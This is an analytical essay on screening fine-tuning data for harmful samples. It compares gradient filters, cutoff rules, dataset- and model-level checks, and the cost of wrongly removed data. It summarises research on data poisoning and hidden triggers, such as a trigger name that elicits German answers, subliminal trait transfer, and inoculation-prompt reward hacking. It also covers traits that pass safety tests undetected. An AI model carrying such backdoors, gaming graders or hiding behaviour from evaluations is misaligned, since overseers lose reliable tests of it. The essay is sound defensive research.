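Hu and colleagues needed only one search in most of the experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful questions and answers. Filtering reduced ASR from 98% to 1%, while summary quality, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed at 0.53. For identity-shift samples, ASR fell from 75% to 1%, whereas a filter using Llama Guard reduced it to 53%. For openly toxic conversations, it fell from 16% to 6%. The results were similar for three other models, and for news, maths and science tasks. On two sets of science questions, accuracy was two or three points lower with the filter, but each set had only 100 test questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

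The results depend heavily on how much of the data is harmful. In the experiments below, the dataset always had 1,000 samples.

| Harmful share | ASR, no filter | ASR after one search | ASR after two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

At 90%, the first search achieved almost nothing. One possible reason is the fallback cutoff, which assumes that most samples are clean. If 9,000 of the 10,000 samples in the running example were harmful, the mean plus two standard deviations would be 5.39, and fewer than 1% of the harmful samples would score above it. The provider can still detect the failure when it tests the model again.

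GradShield uses the two-groups model but not the rest of the empirical Bayes approach. It doesn't report a probability of harm for each sample, limit an error rate or use the costs of mistakes. It uses safety and usefulness targets instead of costs, but Hu and colleagues don't give values for these targets or for how much better the mixture has to fit.

That last choice can matter a lot. Suppose GradShield assigns each sample to the more likely group, as is usual. In the running example, a good fit of two curves would put the cutoff near 3.03, which is right if a miss and a wrong removal are equally bad. The fallback would put it near 2.12 and flag 81 harmful samples and 170 clean ones, which is right if a miss is about 16 times as bad as a wrong removal. Clearer evidence of a harmful group would therefore make the filter more lenient, for no good reason. A second search might correct this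 if the 51 remaining harmful samples made the model fail its safety test.

The fallback flags samples even when none are harmful. If the scores in a clean dataset are normally distributed, it flags the roughly 2.3% that lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, or about 230 out of 10,000. GradShield should rarely filter a clean dataset, though, because it filters only after a model has failed the safety test.

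*RoboDrop* (2026), a filter for robot training data, is closer to the cost rule. It chooses between fitting one bell curve and two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. If one curve is enough, RoboDrop keeps everything. Otherwise, it removes each recording whose probability of belonging to the worse group exceeds a cutoff, which a developer could set to $C/(C+M)$.

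In a test on four real tasks, each with 100 recordings, 20 of them by less skilled operators, this automatic rule raised the robot's average success rate from 35% to 67.5%. Removing exactly 20%, the true share of poor recordings, gave 63.75%. The difference was only three successes in 80 trials, so the two rules are about equally good, but the automatic rule did this without being given the true share.

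### Too few harmful samples to fit

Poor recordings made up a fifth of RoboDrop's real-world data, and harmful samples made up at least 9% of the data in GradShield's experiments. The results therefore don't show that the approach works when only 1% of the data is harmful.

The running example is close to the limit for estimating the base rate. *Optimal rates of convergence for estimating the null density* (2010) describes estimation as much more challenging when the share of unusual cases is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1% for 10,000 samples. If the developer knew both curves exactly, they could estimate the base rate as 1% give or take about 0.14 percentage points. But they also have to learn the shape of the harmful curve from the 100 harmful samples, only about half of which stand out from the clean ones.

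Estimating the probability of harm at a particular score is even harder. Between scores of 3.0 and 3.2, the developer would expect about 6.6 clean samples and 7.9 harmful ones. By chance, the total could easily be 11 or 18 instead, which would make the estimated chance that a sample in that range is clean 60% or 36%. Fitting a smooth curve reduces this noise by using neighbouring scores, but only if the curve has the right shape.

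By a rough calculation, BIC would nearly always detect the harmful group in the running example. It would usually miss 10 harmful samples among 10,000, and would detect 10 among 1,000 about half the time. When BIC misses the group, RoboDrop's rule keeps every harmful sample. GradShield's fallback is probably better for a safety filter in that case, because with 10 harmful samples among 10,000, it would catch about eight of them while wrongly removing about 220 clean samples.

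### Misjudging the clean scores

The local rate near the cutoff depends on the extreme upper end of the clean distribution, where there is little data. Suppose the clean scores in the running example follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to keep the same mean and standard deviation. Its heavier tails raise the number of clean samples above 3.03 from 12 to 56. A developer who assumed a normal distribution would count most of the 44 extra samples as harmful.

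Efron found errors of this kind in real studies. In one comparison of breast cancer patients, BH selected 107 genes when he assumed the textbook distribution for irrelevant genes, and none when he estimated that distribution from the data. In an HIV study, the same change raised the number from 22 to 180.

His method fits a bell curve to the central scores, assuming that nearly all of them come from irrelevant genes. Having to estimate the curve makes the results less precise. In a simulation with 1,500 cases, 10% of them genuine, the typical error in the local rate at a score of 3 was about 8% of its value when he knew the distribution of irrelevant cases, and 25% when he had to estimate it. Cai adds that the method works badly when genuine cases are common, because the central scores then no longer come mostly from irrelevant cases. A fine-tuning filter that used this method could therefore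 go wrong on a heavily poisoned dataset, as well as on one with very few harmful samples.

A calibration set avoids this assumption, but even a representative one has to be large enough to show the shape of the tail. Out of 1,000 clean samples, only about one would score above 3.03.

### Clean data with two groups of its own

Even a perfect fit can't show that the upper group is harmful. Suppose all 10,000 samples in a dataset are harmless, but 1,000 of the answers are lists, which score three points higher on average than the rest. The scores would look the same as those of a dataset with 1,000 harmful samples. If the developer treated missing a harmful sample as being as bad as removing a harmless one, the cutoff would be 2.23 and the filter would wrongly flag about 890 samples. More data would make the developer more confident in the mistake. The developer can't assume that the lists are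 safe either, since He and colleagues found that training on lists could damage Llama-2.

Differences in how groups are scored can also hide harmful samples. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes a test on poisoned images, using a detector that scores each class of image on its own scale. Removing the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall caught 23.3% of the poisoned ones, because 2,372 of the removed images were outside the class that contained nearly all the poison. Removing the same number from within that class caught 80.5%.

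A developer could fit the two-groups model separately to each kind of text, such as lists, code or dialogue. That would keep harmless differences in format from being mistaken for harm, but each fit would have even fewer harmful samples. If the 100 harmful samples in the running example were spread evenly over ten kinds of text, each fit would have 10 among 1,000, which is about the point at which BIC stops detecting them reliably.

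## The case against relying on a cutoff for single samples

Most risk scores depend on the sample and the starting model but not on the rest of the dataset. Some researchers think it is a mistake to judge samples individually, because harm can come from how samples combine and from which model is trained on them. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, concludes that defences which look for individually harmful samples are limited in principle.

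### Clean data that brings out a hidden behaviour

The clearest evidence that the effects of samples combine comes from Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of poisoned samples, which come from a source with a chosen trait, and clean samples, which don't. Every poisoned prompt contained a trigger, usually the user name Michael. They asked the models unrelated questions, with and without the trigger, and counted the answers that showed the trait.

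In the main experiment, the trait was answering in German. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses that consisted of whole numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned samples contain no German. The clean samples are lists that the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the poisoned lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same poisoned lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

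Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and training on twenty times as many produced at most 4%. When Clarke and colleagues added clean lists, Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, went from 0% to 98.7%, though it also learned the trait without clean lists when trained on 50,000 or more poisoned ones.

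A second experiment used a trait that matters for safety. In the poisoned samples, an assistant gamed the grading criterion on small tasks, under a system prompt that gave passing the grading script as its only goal. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" so that a model ties the bad behaviour to the instruction and behaves well without it. The clean samples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Each training set had 970 samples. When all of them were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were poisoned, the figure rose to 15.7%. The model trained on that 20% mix gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time under the ordinary prompt, so a safety test that used only that prompt would have missed the problem.

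The effect is modest, and Clarke and colleagues measured each run at its worst point in training. They built the poisoned data themselves and tested only two small language models. But the pattern appeared again with a quite different trait, a 19th-century persona that models pick up from old bird names, and in a small image classifier.

### Removing samples can raise or lower the risk

The image classifier shows that adding clean data can raise or lower the risk. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained network then labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

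A filter can therefore make things worse by removing only some of the poisoned data. In another version of the German experiment, the dataset always had 30,000 lists. The rate of German answers was 0% when all the lists were poisoned and 58.7% when 30% were. A filter that caught 70% of the poisoned lists in the fully poisoned set would have created the hidden behaviour if the developer had replaced them with clean lists to keep the dataset's size constant, as Chen and colleagues did in their pretraining experiments.

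Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the task of continuing a list always occurs together with the name Michael. The model could link German to either, and it links German mostly to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, so the model links German to the name instead. If there are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean samples, their regression model predicts that the trained model will show a share

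$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

of the trait when it sees the trigger. Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The illustrative values are $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$.

The formula also gives the effect of removing one sample. When $q = 1$, removing a clean list reduces $L$ by about $n_p^2/(a+n_c)^2$ times as much as removing a poisoned list. The table shows this for 5,000 poisoned lists.

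| Clean lists in the dataset | Predicted share of the trait | Effect of removing one clean list, relative to one poisoned list |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 23 times as large |
| 5,000 | 63% | About equal |
| 20,000 | 73% | 1/16 as large |
| 100,000 | 76% | 1/400 as large |

In the first row, the clean lists have a more harmful effect on the model than the poisoned ones. In the last row, the same clean lists are almost harmless. A gradient score computed once, on the starting model, would give each list the same value in every row. Hu and colleagues' leave-one-out definition of harm accounts for the other samples, but their approximation of it does not.

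The regression is only a rough guide. It doesn't explain why Gemma could learn from poisoned lists alone, or why adding clean data weakens the effect again once a training batch contains less than one poisoned sample on average.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The German lists are an example of *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. In their main experiment, a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The same thing happens with code and written reasoning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that it also happens with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Paraphrases from a teacher that liked dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points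 when the text contradicted that preference. A content classifier can't detect the teacher's preference in such samples because their content doesn't express it.

Whether the trait passes on depends heavily on which model is learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal representations. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher along this direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student built on the same model can reproduce those numbers more accurately by shifting the same way, which also makes it like owls. Another model represents owls differently, so the same shift helps it less in predicting the numbers. In the paper's comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, each model's directions helped it predict its own trait-influenced text, but OLMo's directions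 made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

The effect of a dataset also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, whose size is called its rank, instead of all the model's parameters. After training on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used in training cut the figure to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

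Nief and colleagues may underestimate the risk when they conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. Clarke and colleagues got the German trait into Gemma by training all the parameters, although in most of those runs it vanished again in later passes over the data. Transfer between different models also seems possible. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which natural-language text carried a trait across architectures, and number lists may just be a poor carrier. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which passes traits through a judge's scores instead of text, describes a pair of traits that transferred to one student model but had a negative estimated effect in another.

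Whether a sample is harmful depends on the training settings as well as the model. Rescoring the data for each model doesn't account for settings such as the LoRA rank, which a customer may also change.

### Judging the whole dataset

One alternative is to accept or reject a dataset as a whole, as OpenAI seems to do. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes the reason given for a rejection, which is that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tries to produce outputs that do. The customer had checked every sample with OpenAI's public moderation tool and asks whether there is a hidden limit on the total risk. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer who received the same message reports that OpenAI accepted the identical dataset for the older GPT-3.5. Neither thread contains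 an answer from OpenAI, so customers don't know how many violating examples it allows.

Counting the flagged samples in a file can work much better than judging each sample separately. In the running example, suppose the provider rejects any file in which more than 123 of the 10,000 samples score above 2.33. This rule would reject about 1% of entirely clean files and almost every file with 100 harmful samples, even though more than half of the flags in those harmful files would be wrong.

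However, this rule needs a cutoff too, and one that is more sensitive to small errors. If a customer's clean samples have a false positive rate of 1.5% instead of 1%, the provider will nearly always reject the file. A cutoff calibrated on 1,000 clean samples can easily be that far off by chance, so the provider would need a much larger calibration set.

The rule also works badly when the harmful share is small. If the file contained 10 harmful samples, the provider would reject it only about 5% of the time. A similar rule would reject a file of a million samples, 100 of them harmful, about 6% of the time. Yet even a small share can compromise a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of very different sizes to a similar degree, although the largest models trained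 on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

Counting flags doesn't solve the problem of combinations either, because the count still comes from scores for single samples. If a filter doesn't flag any of the German lists individually, the count for 5,000 of them will be zero.

### Judging the trained model

Testing the trained model measures the combined effect of the samples, the model and the training settings. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many examples in any category fail. Each category has its own pass threshold, which OpenAI doesn't publish. Someone still has to decide how many failures are acceptable, just as someone has to set a cutoff for single samples.

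A test can find only the behaviour it elicits, so GradShield is also limited by the trusted safety test it relies on. Running more questions under the ordinary prompt would not have revealed the extra misalignment in Clarke and colleagues' model, which appeared only under the inoculation prompt or a similar one. Testing for the teacher's own trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that data from a teacher with one favourite colour can shift a student's preference for other colours.

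Vo and colleagues found that a model can score zero on a test for a trait it still has. They trained a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its number lists, and repeated this for ten generations. The last generation still mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers. When they removed the default system prompt, none of its answers mentioned owls, so a developer who had tested only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. But its internal representations were still shifted towards the first teacher's on every question, and adding that shift to the untrained model made it mention owls even without the system prompt.

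In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for unknown traits in the trained parameters instead. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each of several datasets written by the same teacher, and record the change in parameters $\Delta_j$. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary around it, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$. This favours directions in which all the datasets push the model by similar amounts. These should include a trait that the teacher puts into everything, but not skills, which should vary from one dataset to another. The developer can then exaggerate the change along the estimated direction to see what it does, and remove it if necessary.

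In tests on animal preferences, this method recovered the traits and suppressed them with almost no effect on the model's performance. But it needs several varied datasets from one teacher, so it suits a lab that trains on its own models' outputs better than a provider with a single customer file. It also returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so a person still has to judge what the direction means.

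### Judging the source or the customer

If samples from a misaligned teacher look normal, it may be easier to examine the teacher than the samples. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* suggests keeping track of where data came from and testing the model that generated it. This wouldn't help with data of unknown origin, and a test of the teacher would miss the same problems as a test of the student.

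A provider can also limit who may fine-tune. OpenAI has gone furthest, closing its service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The page gives no safety reason, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI considers its filters inadequate. Limits on access can reduce deliberate misuse, but they don't prevent a trusted customer from submitting data that is harmful by accident, or stop people from training open models on their own computers.

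### What single-sample scores still catch

Single-sample scores are still useful because many damaging samples can be detected one at a time, as the experiments with GradShield and DataShield showed. If the harm in those datasets had come mainly from combinations of samples, ranking each sample separately could hardly have worked so well.

Even harm that depends on combinations usually needs a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones before it answered Michael in German. A filter could have prevented this by leaving fewer than that, but only with a low miss rate. Removing half of 5,000 poisoned lists lowers the share of the trait predicted by the regression formula only from 76% to 62%. Removing three quarters, as the cutoff of 2.33 does in the running example, lowers it to 45%, and removing 99% lowers it to 3%.

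It is unclear whether any practical score could find 99% of the poisoned lists. A gradient score can measure whether training on a list makes German answers more likely, but only if the developer already suspects German. Clarke and colleagues suggest a remedy that removes no samples. Before mixing data from several sources, developers would delete or standardise anything that identifies the source, such as templates or tags. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested this as a defence, but when they deleted the names from all the prompts, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine versions of the experiment they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

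## What wrongly removed samples cost the model

The German number lists would require catching 99% of the harmful samples, which takes a cutoff of about 0.67 in the running example. That cutoff also flags about 2,480 clean samples, a quarter of the clean data.

If losing clean samples does the model little harm, the developer should accept the loss. Limiting the miss rate, or even removing the top 20%, then looks sensible, and limiting the FDR has little benefit. If the harm is large, limits on the FDR or the false positive rate make more sense, and the cost rule gives a higher cutoff. Developers who tune the cutoff on the trained model can use the test to measure the harm, but only if it covers whatever the model lost. The amount of harm matters least to people who would judge the whole dataset or the trained model, since they remove few individual samples.

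A wrong removal leaves the model with less data. If wrong removals cluster in one topic, the model may also lose most of its examples of that topic. Someone also has to review the flags or deal with a rejected file.

### Less data to learn from

Researchers can measure the first effect by removing samples at random and seeing how much worse the model does its job. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned three models on four ordinary datasets in turn: general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. Their filter measures the size of each sample's gradient. They expected large gradients where the target answer differs greatly from what the safety-trained model would produce, so that training on those samples would tend to undo the safety training.

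In each batch, they dropped samples with unusually high or low loss, then trained on the 20% of the batch whose gradients were closest to the median size. They also tried training on the samples with the smallest gradients. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR), then task accuracy, both averaged over the training stages.

| Model | All data | Random selection | Moderate gradients | Smallest gradients |
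|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 36.7% / 59.1% | 31.1% / 58.9% | 10.2% / 60.9% | 8.4% / 60.1% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 44.2% / 46.5% | 31.9% / 46.8% | 18.3% / 46.4% | 13.3% / 44.5% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 16.6% / 54.2% | 11.8% / 55.0% | 6.0% / 58.1% | 3.0% / 56.3% |

On these tasks, training on a random selection, apparently also 20% of the data, left accuracy within a point of training on everything. Selecting samples with moderate gradients made the models much safer than random selection did, with about the same or higher accuracy. Selecting samples with the smallest gradients produced the safest models, but their accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with moderate gradients.

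Bach and colleagues also varied the share of the data they kept, using Qwen3-4B. Accuracy was 59.3% when they kept 10%, 58.1% at 20%, and about 57% at 40% and 60%. Accuracy was therefore highest at the strictest setting, although they describe that setting as slightly worse for the tasks.

These models had probably learned most of what they needed for school maths and reading comprehension before fine-tuning, so more samples helped little. Training on all the medical questions even lowered Qwen3-4B's maths accuracy to 44%. A customer teaching a model new facts or an unfamiliar format would presumably lose more from wrongly removed samples.

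Still, other studies also found that removing data did little harm to benchmark scores. When Reddy and colleagues discarded 20% of Tulu 3, their models largely kept or improved their scores on general, coding, maths and medical benchmarks. The pretraining filters from Anthropic and EleutherAI also left general benchmark scores roughly unchanged. If wrong removals are random, most developers can probably lose 5% or 10% of their clean data without much effect on performance.

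### When the wrong flags cluster

In the running example, a cutoff of 1.36 limits the miss rate to 5% and wrongly flags 868 clean samples, or 8.8% of the clean data. Suppose 1,000 of the clean samples are about tax law. If the wrong flags fall at random, the filter removes about 88 of the tax law samples and leaves about 912. If all 868 wrongly flagged samples are about tax law, it leaves 132.

As a rough guide, suppose the model's error on a topic falls by 20% each time its number of samples doubles, and that samples on one topic don't help with another. Random removal then raises the error on every topic by about 3%. Clustered removal raises the error on tax law by 92% and doesn't change the error on other topics. The false positive rate is 8.8% in both cases, and a benchmark with no tax questions would show no damage from clustered removal.

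Clustering also means that wrong removals don't all do equal damage. With 132 tax samples left, losing one more does about 15 times as much damage as losing the first of the 1,000.

Wrong flags can easily concentrate on one topic, even if they don't all fall there. If a scorer rates tax law samples 2.5 points too high, the same cutoff flags about 870 of the 1,000 tax samples, as well as the usual 8.8% of samples on other topics.

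A real filter can wrongly remove far more samples from one dataset than from another. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter for backdoor samples in fine-tuning data and tests it on four datasets with no poisoned samples. The filter kept 97.17% of samples on average, but only 89.36% of WebQA, a question-answering dataset. This implies that it kept about 99.8% of the other three, so its false positive rate was about 0.2% on those and 10.6% on WebQA.

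The large-gradient samples that Bach and colleagues avoid are also far from random. In an audit of 10,000 samples from Dolly, answers in the large-gradient samples averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those with moderate gradients. Classification tasks made up 28.6% of the large-gradient samples but only about 13% of Dolly. Bach and colleagues see no fairness concern, because the filter reacts to the format of an answer and not to its subject or to anyone's demographics. But if a customer's file mixes long support chats with short classification examples, the filter would mostly remove the classification examples.

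Other scorers put different samples at risk of removal. Zhang and colleagues found that their measure gave high scores mostly to open-ended questions with long answers. Reddy and colleagues' filter removed many failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems, and direct coding tasks. Many of these samples may be harmful, so some of the removals may have been correct. But developers can't assume that a filter will keep a certain kind of data just because it kept that kind in someone else's experiment.

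Clusters of mistakes are easier to detect than individual ones. A developer can group the data by topic, language and format, and compare the share of samples flagged in each group, without knowing which flags are wrong. A group that loses 80% of its samples is worth a closer look, whatever the reason. Reddy and colleagues released a tool that lets developers change the share of Tulu 3 they remove, or filter only certain subsets of it.

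### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter can also lose less clean data by removing smaller pieces. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford pretrained models from scratch and tried to keep out medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. They compared a filter that removes whole documents with one that classifies each token (a word or part of a word). One version of the token filter lets the model read medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The other version also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them.

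Researchers tried cutoffs that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each one. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter reduced the model's biology ability less than the document filter did. One article in their data describes hydroponic farming and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove just the medical phrases.

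In larger models of 1.8 billion parameters, both filters brought scores on medical entrance and licensing exams close to chance. The token filter also slightly lowered biology scores but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. As with Anthropic's filter, the side effect appeared in the subject closest to the unwanted topic, where a broad average would hide it.

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the cutoff and training a larger model, but aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything.

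This supports a low cutoff for a weak scorer if the developer has plenty of data and a large model. It is less reassuring when a fine-tuning file has only 50 samples on some topic.

A token filter doesn't necessarily need token labels. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers by giving each token the label of its whole sentence or document, and these filtered only slightly less well than classifiers trained on token labels. When the labels came from a weak classifier, a stronger token classifier trained on them outperformed the weak one, but the equivalent document classifier did worse than the classifier that supplied its labels.

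### Losing examples of bad behaviour

So far the only cost has been usefulness. Some experiments suggest that removing unpleasant text can make a model less safe.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which shifts a model's internal representations in a chosen direction while it writes. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100.

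| Pretraining data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean only** | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| **10% from 4chan** | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on some toxic text was more toxic at first but much easier to correct. Li and colleagues think this is because it represented toxicity more clearly and separately from other concepts. Strong steering damaged its general language ability more than the clean model's, so its result in the last column looks better than it should. But medium steering brought its toxicity down to 8.2, with slightly less damage than the clean model suffered in reaching 19.8. The benefit shrank when toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data.

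The evidence on attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an attack that optimises the wording of a request succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the other model. With only 200 test requests, this gap could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar problem with strict filtering. They rated web text for harm from 0 to 5, then pretrained one model on all of it and another only on text rated 0. Both models then went through safety training and were fine-tuned on ordinary school maths. After this, the attack success rate (ASR) was 38.8% for the model trained on everything and 43.8% for the one trained only on the safest text. ASR can vary by several points between training runs, so the increase may not be real, but the strict filter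 clearly didn't produce a large improvement. The two models' average scores across nine general benchmarks were almost the same, at 42.8% and 42.7%.

This seems to conflict with the success of the filters for weapons-related knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the results differ because the filters remove different kinds of content. A model may need to have seen toxic text to recognise and avoid that style of behaviour, but this doesn't apply to precise scientific facts.

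Rathi and Radford's results mostly fit this idea. When they trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, the models whose medical tokens they had hidden refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models did, without refusing ordinary requests more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are being used in a toxic way. But even a knowledge filter can make a model harder to control, since models trained with the document filter refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

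The lesson for fine-tuning is limited, because the model has already seen a lot of toxic text in pretraining, and losing 868 clean samples won't remove its concept of toxicity. The more likely danger is that the filter removes refusals. A content classifier might flag a sample in which the model declines to explain how to make a bomb, because the sample contains alarming words. Removing enough of these samples would weaken the refusal behaviour the developer wants to protect. Refusals are clean by definition, but losing them makes the model somewhat less safe as well as less useful.

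### The burden on customers and reviewers

Reviewing flags also takes time. If a reviewer needs two minutes per sample, the 174 flags at a cutoff of 2.33 take about six hours, and the 963 flags at 1.36 take 32 hours. At the lower cutoff, the reviewer finds one harmful sample for every nine false alarms, and may well start approving samples without reading them properly. Reviewing the samples that Reddy and colleagues removed from Tulu 3 would take one person about three years full-time.

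Microsoft's service fails the whole fine-tuning job if its check finds any content above the permitted severity, so one wrongly flagged sample can block a customer's entire file. Under such a rule, a false positive rate of 0.01% per sample would block about 63% of harmless files with 9,900 samples, if the errors were independent. A low cutoff that does little harm when a developer silently drops flagged samples could therefore do much more when a provider rejects whole files.

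The published experiments provide little evidence about this burden, which could easily outweigh the effect on the model. If so, the provider can reduce it by handling flagged samples differently, without raising the cutoff.

### Alternatives to deletion

A developer can give a flagged sample less weight, mask part of it, rewrite it or ask a person to check it. The cost rule extends to all of these, with the same probability of harm $p$, cost of a wrong removal $C$ and cost of a miss $M$. Suppose a treatment preserves a share $v$ of a clean sample's value, leaves a share $h$ of a harmful sample's damage, and costs $r$ to carry out. Its expected cost is

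$$(1-p)(1-v)\,C + p\,h\,M + r .$$

The developer should compare this with the expected costs of keeping and deleting the sample, and choose the cheapest option.

**Down-weighting.** *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that infers a safety weight for every sample, trains with those weights, and repeats both steps until they converge. The advantage over a sharp cutoff is smaller than it looks. If a sample with weight $w$ provides a share $w$ of its value and does a share $w$ of its damage, the expected lost value plus damage is $(1-w)(1-p)C + wpM$. This is linear in $w$, so the best weight is always 0 or 1, the same as with a cutoff. Intermediate weights help only if, say, half the weight preserves more than half the value. It is at least as likely that half the weight preserves more than half the damage, because a few harmful samples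 can do most of the damage.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method that scores every token in the responses, ranks the tokens across the whole dataset, and masks a fixed share, those ranked riskiest, so that they don't count toward the loss. A long clean answer with a few suspicious words then loses only those words. This should work well if the harm is concentrated in a few tokens. If He and colleagues are right that lists do damage through their opening tokens, masking the "1." might remove most of the damage and almost none of the value. Masking should work badly for the German number lists, where no single token carries the trait. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related method already used in pretraining, an automated filter that removes some text and redacts other parts, such as personal data.

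Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite mildly and moderately harmful web text as educational material that explains the risks. For example, it turned a web page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. Adding the rewritten text to the safest text lowered ASR from 43.8% to 33.6%, and the benchmark average rose slightly to 43.5%. Adding refusals made from the worst text lowered ASR to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. These additions also taught the models new safety lessons, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from keeping information that filtering would have removed.

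Rewriting flagged samples instead of deleting them also reduces how much data a wrong flag removes. One classifier that Maini and colleagues tested rated an article about robotic sunglasses 4 for harm, citing self-harm and radiation, because the article jokingly described the sun as a ball sending radiation at people. A deletion filter would remove the whole article, but a rewrite would probably keep the part about the sunglasses.

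**Review.** A perfect reviewer preserves all the value of clean samples and removes all the harmful ones, so only the reviewer's time counts.

The table applies the formula to the running example, treating a miss as 20 times as harmful as a wrong removal. The values of $v$, $h$ and $r$ are guesses, and harm is measured in units of one wrong removal.

| Treatment | $v$ | $h$ | $r$ | Scores treated this way | Scores deleted | Total cost |
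|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deletion only** | – | – | – | – | above 2.03 | 542 |
| **Masking** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.57 to 2.50 | above 2.50 | 410 |
| **Rewriting** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.44 to 2.74 | above 2.74 | 325 |
| **Perfect review** | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.50 to 3.49 | above 3.49 | 280 |

If the developer can also mask samples, which is gentler than deleting them, it should start acting at a lower score than it would with deletion alone, but delete only at a higher one. If it masked everything above 1.57 and deleted nothing, the total harm would be 637, which is worse than with deletion alone, because the most suspicious samples would still do a fifth of their damage.

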